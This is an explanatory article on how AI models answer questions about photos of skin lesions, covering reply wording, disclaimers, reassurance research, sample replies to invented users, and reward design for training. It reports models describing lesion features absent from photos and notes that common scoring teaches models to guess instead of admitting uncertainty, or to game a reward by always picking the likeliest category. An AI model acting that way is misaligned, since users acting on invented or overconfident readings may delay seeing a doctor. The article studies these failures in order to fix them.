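If the user says a doctor has already called the lesion fine, the assistant should ask when the doctor looked at it and whether it has changed since. If a GP checked a mole in March and it began to grow in July, the GP's opinion doesn't account for the growth, and the assistant should advise the user to go back and mention it. "My doctor said it was fine" can also mean that the doctor glanced at the lesion during an appointment about something else, or looked at a different mole.

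If a user says a doctor has cleared the spot, that should not affect how the assistant reads the photo, because it doesn't change what the photo shows. But models don't reliably separate what they are told from what they see. Wrong skin-type labels seemed to make ChatGPT drop some cancers from its lists, and remarks from relatives and friends made ChatGPT Health's advice less stable in borderline cases. No study appears to have tested how a doctor's reported all-clear affects a model's response to skin photos.

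Opinions from people who haven't properly examined the lesion deserve less weight, but they are sometimes based on a useful observation. If a user says "My husband says it's always been there", an old photo could show whether he is right. "I'm sure it's melanoma" isn't evidence by itself, but the person may have noticed something that made them sure, so the assistant should ask what it was.

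## How to word the answer

Once an assistant has a photo and some answers from the user, it has to tell them what to do in a few sentences. A good reply has four parts, in this order:

1. The advice, with a time limit: "Show this spot to a doctor within two weeks."
2. The reason, in terms of what the user reported or what the photo shows: "It has grown for two months, and one edge is darker than the rest."
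3. What the photo can't settle: "A harmless spot and a melanoma can look the same in a picture."
4. Safety-netting: "If it bleeds or starts to grow faster, ask to be seen sooner."

All four fit into about 100 words, but chatbots usually write much more. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patients' questions to four models. The models' average reply length ranged from 215 words (Claude Sonnet 4) to 785 (Grok 3). A user could easily miss a time limit near the end of a 785-word reply.

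### Why the advice comes before the diagnosis

A list of possible diagnoses, such as "seborrhoeic keratosis, mole or melanoma", leaves the user with the hardest step, working out how soon to see a doctor. Users in Bean and colleagues' experiment struggled to tell a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. Some people will stop reading if the reply opens with a harmless diagnosis, and some will take in little else if it opens with "melanoma".

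A diagnostic name can also cause worry. *Quantifying the psychological and behavioural consequences of a diagnostic label*, a review of conditions other than cancer, found that after screening, anxiety tended to rise in people who received a label and fall in those who didn't, though the size of the effect varied a lot between studies. In *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, people who read their results alone on a patient website had 2.7 times the odds of worrying more if the result was abnormal. A chatbot user similarly has nobody there to explain what happens next.

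Even so, the assistant should not avoid the word "melanoma". If the user asks whether the spot could be melanoma, the assistant should say that it could, and that this is why it advises a visit. The advice comes first only so that the person already knows the next step when they reach the frightening word.

One argument for describing the lesion before giving the advice is that a language model writes from start to finish, so if it begins with the advice, it may settle on that advice before it has examined the picture. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested a prompt that makes a model describe the lesion before choosing a diagnosis, and in the paper's examples the model then paid more attention to the lesion. An assistant can get the same benefit by writing the description in its private reasoning and then opening its reply with the advice.

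### Reasons that the user can check

Assistants sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture. In an example from the same paper, Google's medical model MedGemma mistook sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for a basal cell carcinoma and cited a "pearly or waxy" lesion that the photo didn't show. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked three models about medical images without attaching any. Claude Opus 4.7 answered melanoma nearly every time when told only that a 65-year-old white man was asking about a "skin mole". This stopped when the prompt said "skin lesion" instead.

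If the assistant writes "The border is irregular", that is weak evidence that it saw an irregular border. "The lower edge is darker than the rest" is a better reason to give, because the user can check it against the mole and object if it's wrong. The reply should also separate what the user reported, such as growth, from what the photo seems to show. A user who spots a mistake about the photo then has no reason to doubt the part about growth.

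### Probability words and numbers

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question, depending on how the AI worded it.

| Wording | Share who relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

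The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 ratings, and some of the smaller gaps may be chance. A wrong trivia answer also does no harm. Still, people relied on "most likely" as often as on "I am sure". An assistant that thinks a mole is 70% likely to be harmless could truthfully write "most likely harmless", and many readers would consider the question settled, even though the remaining 30% is ten times NICE's threshold for an urgent referral.

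An assistant can be unsure what a spot is but quite sure that a doctor should see it, so it should express doubt only about the diagnosis. If it writes "I'm not sure, but maybe have it checked", the user may discount the advice along with the diagnosis.

A natural frequency gives a risk as a count of people, such as "of 100 people with a spot like this, about 3 have skin cancer and 97 don't". Psychologists have found that people generally reason better with these counts than with percentages, partly because a count makes clear which group the number describes. All the counts in a reply should be out of the same total, because many people misjudge whether 1 in 50 or 1 in 200 is the greater risk.

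Finding a number worth stating is harder. Assistants' own confidence figures are too unreliable, so the number should come from a study of similar patients or from a model that its developer has recalibrated for users. Without either, the assistant can convey the level of risk well enough by saying how soon to see a doctor. Most people will understand that "within two weeks" is more serious than "at a routine appointment".

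### How far a good result reassures people

Many people who send a photo of a harmless mole mainly want to stop worrying, and a good result may help less than they expect. I.M. Matters (2013) describes a review of 14 randomised trials with 3,828 patients who were unlikely to be seriously ill. Their chance of serious illness was about 0.5% to 3%, according to TheNNT's *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance*. Referral thresholds for moles are in roughly the same range. Diagnostic tests had no clear effect on worry about illness in three of the trials, or on general anxiety in two. The result for worry is imprecise, and the data are still compatible with tests reducing the odds of worry by almost half.

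It may help to explain beforehand what a normal result would mean. *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms* describes a trial in patients with chest pain. After testing, the average reassurance score was 42.0 for patients who had discussed this in advance, 39.2 for those who got a pamphlet and 35.8 for those who got neither, and the difference lasted at least a month. In a later pilot trial, *An intervention to reassure patients about test results*, discussion was not consistently better than a pamphlet, and only about half of each group counted as reassured at one and six months. An assistant should therefore explain once what "looks harmless" does and doesn't mean. If the user is still worried, a routine visit will probably help more than repeated reassurance.

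Too much reassurance is more dangerous than too little. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of people who had seen a doctor about symptoms and received an all-clear. Some later delayed going back because they assumed new symptoms were harmless too. Others delayed because they had felt dismissed or were afraid of seeming like hypochondriacs. The effect could last for months or years.

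One of these studies covered 242 patients with bowel cancer. Diagnosis took 10.2 months for patients who had first received a different diagnosis and 2.4 months for the rest. It took 6.8 months when a doctor had told the patient not to worry or to keep monitoring their symptoms, and 4.4 months otherwise. The effect of reassurance is probably smaller than these gaps, since a wrong first diagnosis delays the right one whatever the patient does. In another study, of head and neck cancer, half of the 155 patients who had received an all-clear waited more than three weeks before going back, and a tenth waited more than four months.

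None of the 19 studies was specifically about skin cancer, and most relied on patients' memories. They are also only indirect evidence for safety-netting. They describe people who delayed when nobody had told them what to do next, but don't measure how many more would have returned if they had been given clear instructions.

They do suggest what the instructions should contain. "Keep an eye on it" resembles the advice to monitor symptoms in the bowel cancer study. It is better to say "If it grows, changes colour or bleeds, see a doctor within two weeks, even if a doctor has already told you it was fine." The last clause is for people who worry about wasting a doctor's time. It will apply to most of the people an assistant refers, because nine in ten urgent cancer investigations end in an all-clear, according to *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*.

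### The decline of disclaimers

Chatbots used to say more often that they weren't doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, half of them malignant. They submitted each item three times, and with each skin image they asked, "What does this image of my skin mean?" They counted explicit statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor.

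Disclaimers fell from 26.3% of replies to questions in the 2022 model to 0.97% in the 2025 models. For images, the researchers report a fall from 19.6% in the 2023 models to 1.05% in the 2025 ones. The skin images gave these results:

| Company | Earlier model | Disclaimers | 2025 model | Disclaimers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 11.8% | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
| xAI | Grok Beta | 3.3% | Grok 3 | 0% |
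| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 33.8% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15–24% (all image types) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% |

The disclaimer rate fell at all four companies, but the 1.05% average is hard to reconcile with these figures. The four 2025 models average about 7% on skin images, and Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers even more often to the other images. The 1.05% average seems to exclude Gemini 2.0 Flash.

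The closest later measurement with images is in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, for which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten chatbots on back pain in November 2025. They found disclaimers in 82.8% of 250 replies to text questions but only 28% of 50 replies about cases with scans. They also counted phrases such as "please consult a professional doctor" as disclaimers, so the rates would probably have been lower under Sharma and colleagues' definition. The scans came from only five cases.

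How often models include disclaimers depends heavily on the test. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that older models included them in 60% to 97% of replies about children's hip X-rays. GPT-4o had the highest rate, yet Sharma and colleagues found almost no disclaimers in later versions of that model.

AI models still commonly advise people to see a doctor, at least in text conversations. In a July 2025 test by Reis and colleagues, 97% of replies indicated that the person should consult a professional. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put mental health questions to 41 models. When a patient or a relative seemed to be asking, 95% of replies recommended a professional, but only 14% said that the model wasn't a doctor or wasn't qualified. Claude Fable 5 recommended a professional in 99% of its replies to patients and included a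 disclaimer in 2%.

These referrals do not always help people decide what to do, because three of the four models that Reis and colleagues tested also gave explicit referrals in response to most of the low-urgency questions.

### General disclaimers and specific doubt

A general disclaimer can warn, in one sentence, people who don't know that a chatbot can misread a photo. Sharma and colleagues want one in every medical reply, adapted to how serious the case is. But the same sentence in every reply can't help a user tell a good answer from a bad one. Disclaimers that appear in only some replies may not help either. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, the share of DeepSeek R1's replies with a disclaimer was almost unrelated to the share that were potentially harmful.

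Studies of readers offer little support for general disclaimers. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to nearly 90% for replies with a disclaimer, and from about 40% to nearly 90% for replies without one. The replies also differed in topic and accuracy, so the comparison can't isolate the disclaimer's effect. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people and found that where a disclaimer was placed made no significant difference to how much it influenced them. Some took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more.

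The evidence is better for expressing doubt about a particular answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI system that was right half the time. For some participants, the researchers added doubt to some of the AI's answers, whether or not those answers were right. The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer.

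| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers with no doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but…" | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 47.8% |

Saying "I'm not sure, but…" raised people's overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal version had a smaller effect that could have been chance. With either wording, people still did much better without the AI when it was wrong. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again, which could matter if they then turned to a worse one.

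Denecke and Gabarron found that tentative wording barely changed how confident a chatbot sounded, which seems to conflict with this. But one of their tentative replies was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", which most people would hear as reassurance.

The assistant can be more specific than "I'm not sure" and say what it can't tell from a skin photo, as in "I can't tell whether the dark area is pigment or a shadow." Kim and colleagues didn't test wording like this, but it gives the user something to do, such as taking another picture in better light. A short general disclaimer at the end does little harm, as long as the developer doesn't count it as a safeguard.

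### Refusing, describing or judging

An assistant could refuse to comment on the photo, describe it without judging it, or rate how urgently the person should see a doctor.

The best argument for refusing comes from the accuracy tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reading of the Stanford photos hardly changed the estimated odds of cancer, so users would lose almost nothing if the assistant withheld such a reading, and it couldn't falsely reassure them. The assistant could still ask about growth and bleeding and advise them based on their answers. However, someone who has only just noticed a ragged, nearly black patch would get no warning based on the photo, and might take the photo to an app that does worse. The argument for refusing will weaken as assistants get better at reading photos.

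If the assistant describes the spot, the user can compare the description with their own skin and use the same words when booking an appointment. The assistant also avoids claiming to know more than it does. But a description can still suggest a diagnosis. Anyone who has seen a poster about the warning signs of skin cancer will take "round, with an even edge and one colour" to mean harmless, and many nodular melanomas fit that description.

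A graded judgement is the only one of these replies that answers the user's question, and the assistant usually knows more than the user about which signs matter. But a wrong judgement gives the user a clear reason to do the wrong thing.

The table shows how each policy would probably affect four invented users. In the refusals here, which are the ordinary kind, the assistant asks no questions and suggests seeing a dermatologist.

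| User | Refusal | Description only | Graded judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 24, small unchanged mole | An unneeded visit, or continued worry | Probably concludes correctly that it can wait | Waits, and knows what to watch for |
| Aged 58, dark spot growing for two months | Same advice as the 24-year-old | May not realise that it is urgent | Goes within two weeks |
| Aged 70, warty growth | Same advice again | Hears "waxy and stuck on" and may never mention it to a doctor | Has a routine visit |
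| Dark skin, new streak under a nail | Same advice again | May blame a forgotten injury | Goes within two weeks |

For current assistants, a graded judgement seems best, as long as it rests mainly on the history the user gives. If an assistant can't ask questions, the next best policy is to refuse to interpret the photo but list the signs that mean the user should see a doctor.

### Replies to the four users

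The 24-year-old sends a photo of a mole on their forearm and writes that it has looked the same for years.

> You don't need an appointment for this mole for now. You say it hasn't changed in years, and in the photo it looks small, round and evenly brown. A photo can't rule out skin cancer, so it's worth keeping this one to compare with later. If the mole grows, changes colour or shape, or bleeds, a doctor should look at it within two weeks. Have you, or a parent, brother or sister, ever had melanoma? If so, I'd suggest a routine check.

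In the first sentence, the assistant says what to do without calling the mole harmless. It makes clear that the lack of change is the user's own report, so the user can correct it. It asks only the question most likely to change the advice and doesn't invite photos of every other mole.

The 58-year-old sends a photo of a dark spot on his shoulder that has grown for two months.

> Please show this spot to a doctor within two weeks. You told me it has been growing for two months, and in the photo the lower edge looks ragged and darker than the rest. These can be signs of melanoma, a serious skin cancer that doctors can usually cure if they remove it early. Most spots like this aren't cancer, but a photo can't show which ones are. When you book, say that the spot is dark and has been growing for two months. If the first appointment is more than two weeks away, ask for an earlier one or try another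 clinic. If it starts to bleed or grow faster, call and ask to be seen sooner.

The reply mentions melanoma only after the advice and the reasons. It adds that early treatment usually works, which makes the bad news easier to act on. The most useful part may be the sentence for the receptionist, who could offer an appointment two months away after hearing only "I'd like a mole checked."

Here is a falsely reassuring reply to the same man, with the faulty phrases in bold:

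> This is **most likely a harmless age spot**, which is **very common in your fifties**. The edge is slightly uneven, but **the spot is small, so there's no cause for concern**. **Keep an eye on it**, and see a dermatologist **if you're worried**. **I'm not a doctor, and this isn't medical advice.**

An alarming reply goes wrong in other ways:

> **This looks like melanoma**, **the deadliest skin cancer**. It has been growing for two months and **may already have spread**. **Go to the emergency department today.** **Every day counts.**

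| Phrase | What is wrong with it |
| --- | --- |
| "most likely a harmless age spot" | Many readers treat "most likely" as certain, and the name comes before any advice |
| "very common in your fifties" | Melanoma also becomes more common with age |
| "the spot is small, so there's no cause for concern" | It mentions a warning sign and then dismisses it, and ignores the growth |
| "Keep an eye on it" | It gives no deadline, and he has already watched the spot grow for two months |
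| "if you're worried" | It makes the visit depend on his mood instead of on the growth |
| "I'm not a doctor, and this isn't medical advice" | It doesn't tell him which part of the reply to doubt |
| "This looks like melanoma" | It omits that most spots like this aren't cancer |
| "the deadliest skin cancer" | It adds fear but doesn't help him decide what to do |
| "may already have spread" | Nothing in the photo or his message suggests this |
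| "Go to the emergency department today" | Staff there would probably send him to another doctor for the biopsy |
| "Every day counts" | There is good reason not to wait for months, but not to fear a delay of a day |

The 70-year-old sends a photo of a brown, warty growth on her chest and writes that it has been there for "a while".

> A doctor should look at this at a routine appointment in the next month or two. It looks like a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless waxy growth that becomes very common with age. A melanoma can occasionally look the same in a photo, but a doctor can usually tell them apart with a special magnifying lens. Has it grown, bled or become sore in the past few months? If it has, or if it starts to, a doctor should see it within two weeks instead.

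A diagnosis lets her wait without much worry. It does less harm here because it comes after the advice and alongside the dangerous alternative. At her age, a routine visit is sensible even if the photo looks harmless. Her answer about growth could still make the visit urgent.

The fourth user says they have dark skin and sends a photo of a brown streak in their thumbnail. The streak appeared about six weeks ago, and they don't remember an injury.

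> I recommend having a doctor examine this nail within two weeks, because you say the streak is new and you don't remember hurting your thumb. Harmless streaks are common in people with dark skin, and this may well be one, but a melanoma under a nail can start the same way, and I can't tell them apart in a photo. It would help to tell the doctor that the streak is new and to leave nail polish off for the appointment. If the streak gets wider, or the colour spreads to the skin around the nail, I recommend asking to be seen sooner.

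A doctor or an assistant could dismiss this streak because skin cancer is rare in people with dark skin and harmless streaks are common. The reply includes the harmless explanation but keeps the two-week limit because the streak is new and has no clear cause. It mentions skin colour only because the user did. The assistant shouldn't guess a user's skin type from a photo of a thumb.

### If the user wants a yes or no, or can't afford a visit

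Suppose the 58-year-old writes back, "Just tell me. Is it cancer, yes or no?"

> I can't answer that from a photo, and a doctor may need to remove the spot to be sure. Of 100 people whose family doctor sees a spot with this many warning signs, roughly 8 have melanoma and 92 don't. That's enough of a risk to see a doctor within two weeks, but there's no need to assume the worst.

In the study behind NICE's checklist, about 8 in 100 lesions that scored 6 or more were melanomas. His spot scores 6, because it has grown and is uneven in both shape and colour. The true figure could plausibly be from about 5 to 12 in 100, so the assistant says "roughly". If it answered "no" instead, it would usually be right about melanoma, but a man with melanoma might then cancel his appointment. If he replies that 8 in 100 doesn't sound too bad, the assistant can agree that he probably doesn't have melanoma and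 repeat its advice, because he hasn't told it anything new about the spot.

He might instead write that he has no insurance and can't afford a dermatologist.

> I'd still have someone examine it within two weeks, but that doesn't have to be a dermatologist. A family doctor or a community health centre can do it, and some centres charge according to income. I'd call first, explain that you have a growing dark spot and no insurance, and ask what the visit and a biopsy would cost and whether they know of any payment plans or free skin checks. If nobody can see you within two weeks, I'd take the earliest appointment you can get. If you tell me roughly where you live, I can help you look for a clinic.

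The time limit stays the same because his finances don't change the chance that the spot is cancer. He needs to know the price of a biopsy as well as the visit, because he may pay for an examination and then have no money to have a suspicious spot removed. The assistant should avoid saying "If you can't afford it, watch it for now", since he could take that to mean waiting is medically safe.

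## How to train an assistant to respond this way

After an assistant has learned from large amounts of text and images, its developer trains it further on how to reply. In supervised training, the assistant learns to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. For both methods, someone must first decide what a good reply to a photo of a mole is.

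### What developers have written down

OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave is the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In the version dated 27 October, OpenAI (2025) includes several rules that affect skin photos:

- On medical matters, the model should give information but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. It should also add a short disclaimer, a suggestion to see a professional, or both.
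- It should express uncertainty when that would affect what the user does, especially if a mistake could cause serious harm. It should normally use words for this and not percentages.
- It shouldn't tell comforting lies, or change a factual answer to agree with the user.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gets dizzy on standing up. Replying "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule, while a good reply explains that orthostatic hypotension is a typical cause and lists the signs that call for a doctor. By the same logic, "This is a seborrhoeic keratosis" would break the rule and "Show this to a doctor within two weeks" would be fine. The rule is less clear on whether an assistant may tell a 24-year-old with an unchanged mole that they don't need an appointment for now, though a cautious reading favours referring everyone.

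In another example, the model is given a blurry photo of a pill bottle. It should ask for the name of the medicine, and it fails if it refuses to help or guesses that the pill is ibuprofen. This supports asking for a second photo when a mole is blurred. But unlike a sharp photo of a pill label, a sharp photo of a mole may not be enough to identify it, and the example doesn't cover that case.

OpenAI also ranks possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking doesn't distinguish a wrong answer that sends someone with a harmless mole to a doctor from one that leads someone with melanoma not to see a doctor.

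The rule on medical advice is a default, so a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can override it. OpenAI says its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. A December update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), is more about character. It describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for Claude, and it plays a large part in Claude's training. Anthropic says it may also give Claude guidelines on specific issues, including medical advice. Those guidelines, and the examples and rewards used in training, probably matter more for skin photos than the general principles do, because being honest and caring isn't enough to decide whether a 1% chance of melanoma justifies seeing a doctor.

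None of the rules described here includes a numerical answer to that question, or a number for how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed melanoma. A developer who uses reinforcement learning has to choose such a number, at least implicitly, because the reward must assign a value to each kind of mistake.

### Rewards set by dermatologists

In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (2023), Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues first trained a specialist classifier in the usual way, on 10,015 dermoscopic images with seven possible diagnoses. Three dermatologists then agreed on a table that gave a reward or penalty for each combination of true diagnosis and answer. The penalties depended on the type of cancer, since missing a melanoma is worse than missing other skin cancers.

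A second, smaller network took the first network's probabilities and internal description of each image as input. It chose a diagnosis, received the reward or penalty from the table, and gradually learned to predict the reward for each possible choice. After training, it picked the choice with the highest predicted reward. The table compares the two networks on 1,511 new images.

| | Ordinary training | Training with the reward table |
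| --- | --- | --- |
| Melanomas named correctly (of 171) | 61.4% | 79.5% |
| Basal cell carcinomas named correctly (of 93) | 79.6% | 87.1% |
| All lesions misdiagnosed (of 1,511) | 298 | 333 |

These percentages mean that the reward-trained network correctly identified 31 more melanomas and 7 more basal cell carcinomas. Because total errors rose by 35, it must have made 73 more errors on the other 1,247 lesions, or about two for each extra cancer it identified. Some were probably mix-ups between two harmless conditions, which would do no damage.

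Two extra errors per extra cancer identified is a very good trade, but the ratio depends on how common cancer is. If 10 of 1,000 users had cancer and the error rates changed by the same amounts, the reward-trained network would identify one or two more cancers and make about 58 more errors on the other lesions. That is about 40 errors per extra cancer, slightly more than the 32 unneeded examinations per cancer that NICE's 3% threshold implies. Users' ordinary moles should be easier to recognise, so the real figure might be lower.

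Barata and colleagues report that accuracy was maintained, with their average rising from 77.8% to 79.2%. That average apparently gives each of the seven diagnoses equal weight, so 35 vascular lesions count as much as 908 moles. The share of all lesions diagnosed correctly fell from 80.3% to 78.0%. This fall is small and probably worth accepting to catch more melanomas.

The reward-trained network also helped doctors more than the ordinary one did. In a test, 89 dermatologists had a sensitivity for melanoma of 62.4% without help, 69.4% with the ordinary network's probabilities and 83.9% with the reward-trained network's.

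A simpler method than reinforcement learning achieved most of this improvement. Barata and colleagues left the first network unchanged and lowered the probability at which it recommended removing a lesion, using thresholds from ten experts. When the only options were to remove a lesion or dismiss it, this method recommended removing 88.9% of the cancers and precancers, compared with 88.0% for the reward-based method and 78.2% with no adjustment. When treating a lesion without surgery was also an option, the threshold method mismanaged 5.2% of the lesions that needed treatment, compared with 13.4% for the reward-based method.

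The reward-based method did better in a third test, on high-risk patients with many moles. The network assessed all of a patient's lesions together and could select some for monitoring. Of 55 very early melanomas, it selected 34 for removal and 11 for monitoring, while the expert thresholds selected only 14 for removal. It also selected 3,045 harmless lesions for monitoring, 42% of the total, which would be a lot of work for a clinic.

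For a general assistant, these results suggest using a threshold to decide whether to refer, since a developer can adjust a threshold without retraining the model. Reinforcement learning may be more useful for the conversation around that decision, where the assistant chooses between asking a question, requesting another photo and giving advice. This extrapolates from a classifier that worked on dermoscopic images and did not hold conversations. The values in the table also came only from doctors, and patients might have chosen different ones.

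Later researchers have applied reinforcement learning to dermatology models that write their answers. For *Skin-R1*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to imitate 2,020 examples of diagnostic reasoning based on a textbook, then rewarded the answers it produced itself. An answer earned 1 point for using the required format, up to 0.75 for the diagnosis (depending on how specific it was), and 0.25 for correctly classing the lesion as benign, malignant or precancerous. They report that Skin-R1 diagnosed skin diseases more accurately than the other models they tested.

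Skin-R1 may diagnose well, but its reward leaves out the main idea of Barata's study, that some errors are worse than others. A model loses 0.25 points whether it calls a melanoma benign or a mole malignant. It therefore earns the most from this part of the reward by always choosing the most likely category, even if that means calling a lesion benign when it has a 40% chance of being cancer.

### Setting the price of a wrong reassurance

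A minimal reward for an assistant needs only three values. Suppose it can either reassure the user or refer them to a doctor. Rightly reassuring someone earns 1 point, wrongly reassuring someone costs k points, and referring earns 0. If the chance of cancer is p, the average reward for reassuring is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × k

This is above zero, and so better than referring, only when p is below 1/(1 + k).

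| Penalty for a wrong reassurance (k) | Reassuring pays when the chance of cancer is below |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 32 | 3% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 199 | 0.5% |

This is the referral threshold with k in place of the ratio of benefit to harm. A developer who wants the assistant to refer people at a 1% chance of cancer should therefore set k to 99.

The formula works only if p is the chance of cancer among users, but a model trained on biopsied lesions will estimate p very differently. In Bhagwat and colleagues' Stanford photos, 26% of the lesions were cancers. An assistant trained on such photos with k at 32 would learn to reassure people only when a lesion had less than a 3% chance of cancer in that collection. If only 1% of users' lesions are cancers, a lesion at that threshold would have about a 0.1% chance of cancer among users, so the threshold would be about thirty times stricter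 than the developer intended.

To get a 3% threshold among users, the developer would have to lower k to about 0.9 for this training set. The model would then reassure people about lesions that have up to a 52% chance of being cancer in the training set. This may well be reckless, because the correction assumes that the harmless lesions doctors biopsy look like everyone else's moles. Those biopsied lesions tend to look more alarming, so the true chance of cancer for a suspicious-looking lesion is probably above 3%. Adding many photos of ordinary moles to the training set is safer than relying on the correction.

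Ordinary moles rarely have a biopsy result, but they can be labeled without one, as in Barata and colleagues' test set. Only 786 of its 1,511 diagnoses came from pathology. Another 458 lesions were labeled harmless because they hadn't changed over at least a year and a half of repeated imaging, and experts agreed on the diagnosis of 260 unremarkable ones by eye.

A reward can also score the assistant's advice on how soon the person should see a doctor. This table uses invented values that reproduce the thresholds worked out earlier for melanoma and basal cell carcinoma.

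| True diagnosis | Advises watching | Advises a routine visit | Advises a visit within two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | −20 | 0 | 2 |
| Melanoma | −200 | 0 | 64 |

If a lesion has a 5% chance of being melanoma and a 95% chance of being harmless, advice to watch it scores an average of −10, a routine visit −0.95 and an urgent visit 0.35, so the model should advise an urgent visit. At a 1% chance of melanoma, a routine visit scores highest. Such a table is better than leaving the values hidden in thousands of raters' preferences because doctors and patients could argue about each number.

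### Confidence targets

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a very similar rule for testing language models in general. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Guessing never lowers a model's score, so developers who train models to do well on these tests also train them to guess rather than say "I don't know".

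Kalai and colleagues would add a confidence target, t, to each question. They would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" loses none. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 9 for 90%, and about 32 for 97%. The 97% target matches the 3% threshold in the mole example, since being 97% sure that a mole is harmless leaves a 3% chance of cancer.

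They add that the model should see the target in its instructions so that it can learn to adjust to different targets. A developer could then use one model with a 1% threshold where users see a GP first and a 3% threshold where they book directly with a dermatologist. If the threshold is hidden in the reward, the model learns only that one. Researchers can also repeat the same questions with several targets and check whether the model makes fewer errors as the target rises.

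Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious, and they consider it impractical for general-purpose tests to match the penalty to real harm, because harm depends on the use. It is practical for skin photos, since the main harms are known and doctors already work with thresholds. The "I don't know" response also needs to change. Even if the assistant has no idea what a growing mole is, it should tell the person to see a doctor.

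### Rewarding honest probabilities

Another option is to train the model to estimate the chance of cancer and apply the threshold separately. This requires a proper scoring rule, which is a reward that is highest on average when the model reports its actual estimate. The Brier score described earlier is an example. A model that gives a lesion a probability q of being cancer receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the lesion is cancer and q² if it isn't.

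Suppose the true chance is 10%. An estimate of 10% has an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The average penalty is 0.10 for an estimate of 0% and 0.13 for an estimate of 30%. The true chance gives the lowest average penalty, so a model can't gain by overstating or understating the risk.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this idea to train a language model to give an answer and its confidence that the answer is right. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports that chance honestly, the average reward is p². This rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right earns the most on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would avoid the penalty but earn nothing.

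The logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, lacks this property and penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. With it, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a small open model, mostly with general knowledge and maths questions. The table shows the results after training on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

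| | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that includes the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly removed the calibration error on the trained task with almost no loss of accuracy. On other tasks it halved the error, but the remaining gap of 21 percentage points is far too large for medical advice, and none of the questions involved images or medicine. An assistant trained to be honest about trivia would therefore probably still need training on skin photos. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

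The Brier score can penalise serious underestimates of rare diseases too lightly. If a lesion has a 3% chance of being cancer and the model estimates 0.1%, its average penalty rises by less than 0.001, although that error could keep someone from seeing a doctor when they should. The logarithmic score penalises the same error almost ninety times as heavily. Its usual drawback doesn't apply if the model only estimates the chance of cancer, because the model's answer can't change whether the lesion is cancer. The logarithmic score is probably the better choice, with a limit on the largest penalties so that a few mislabelled photos don't dominate training.

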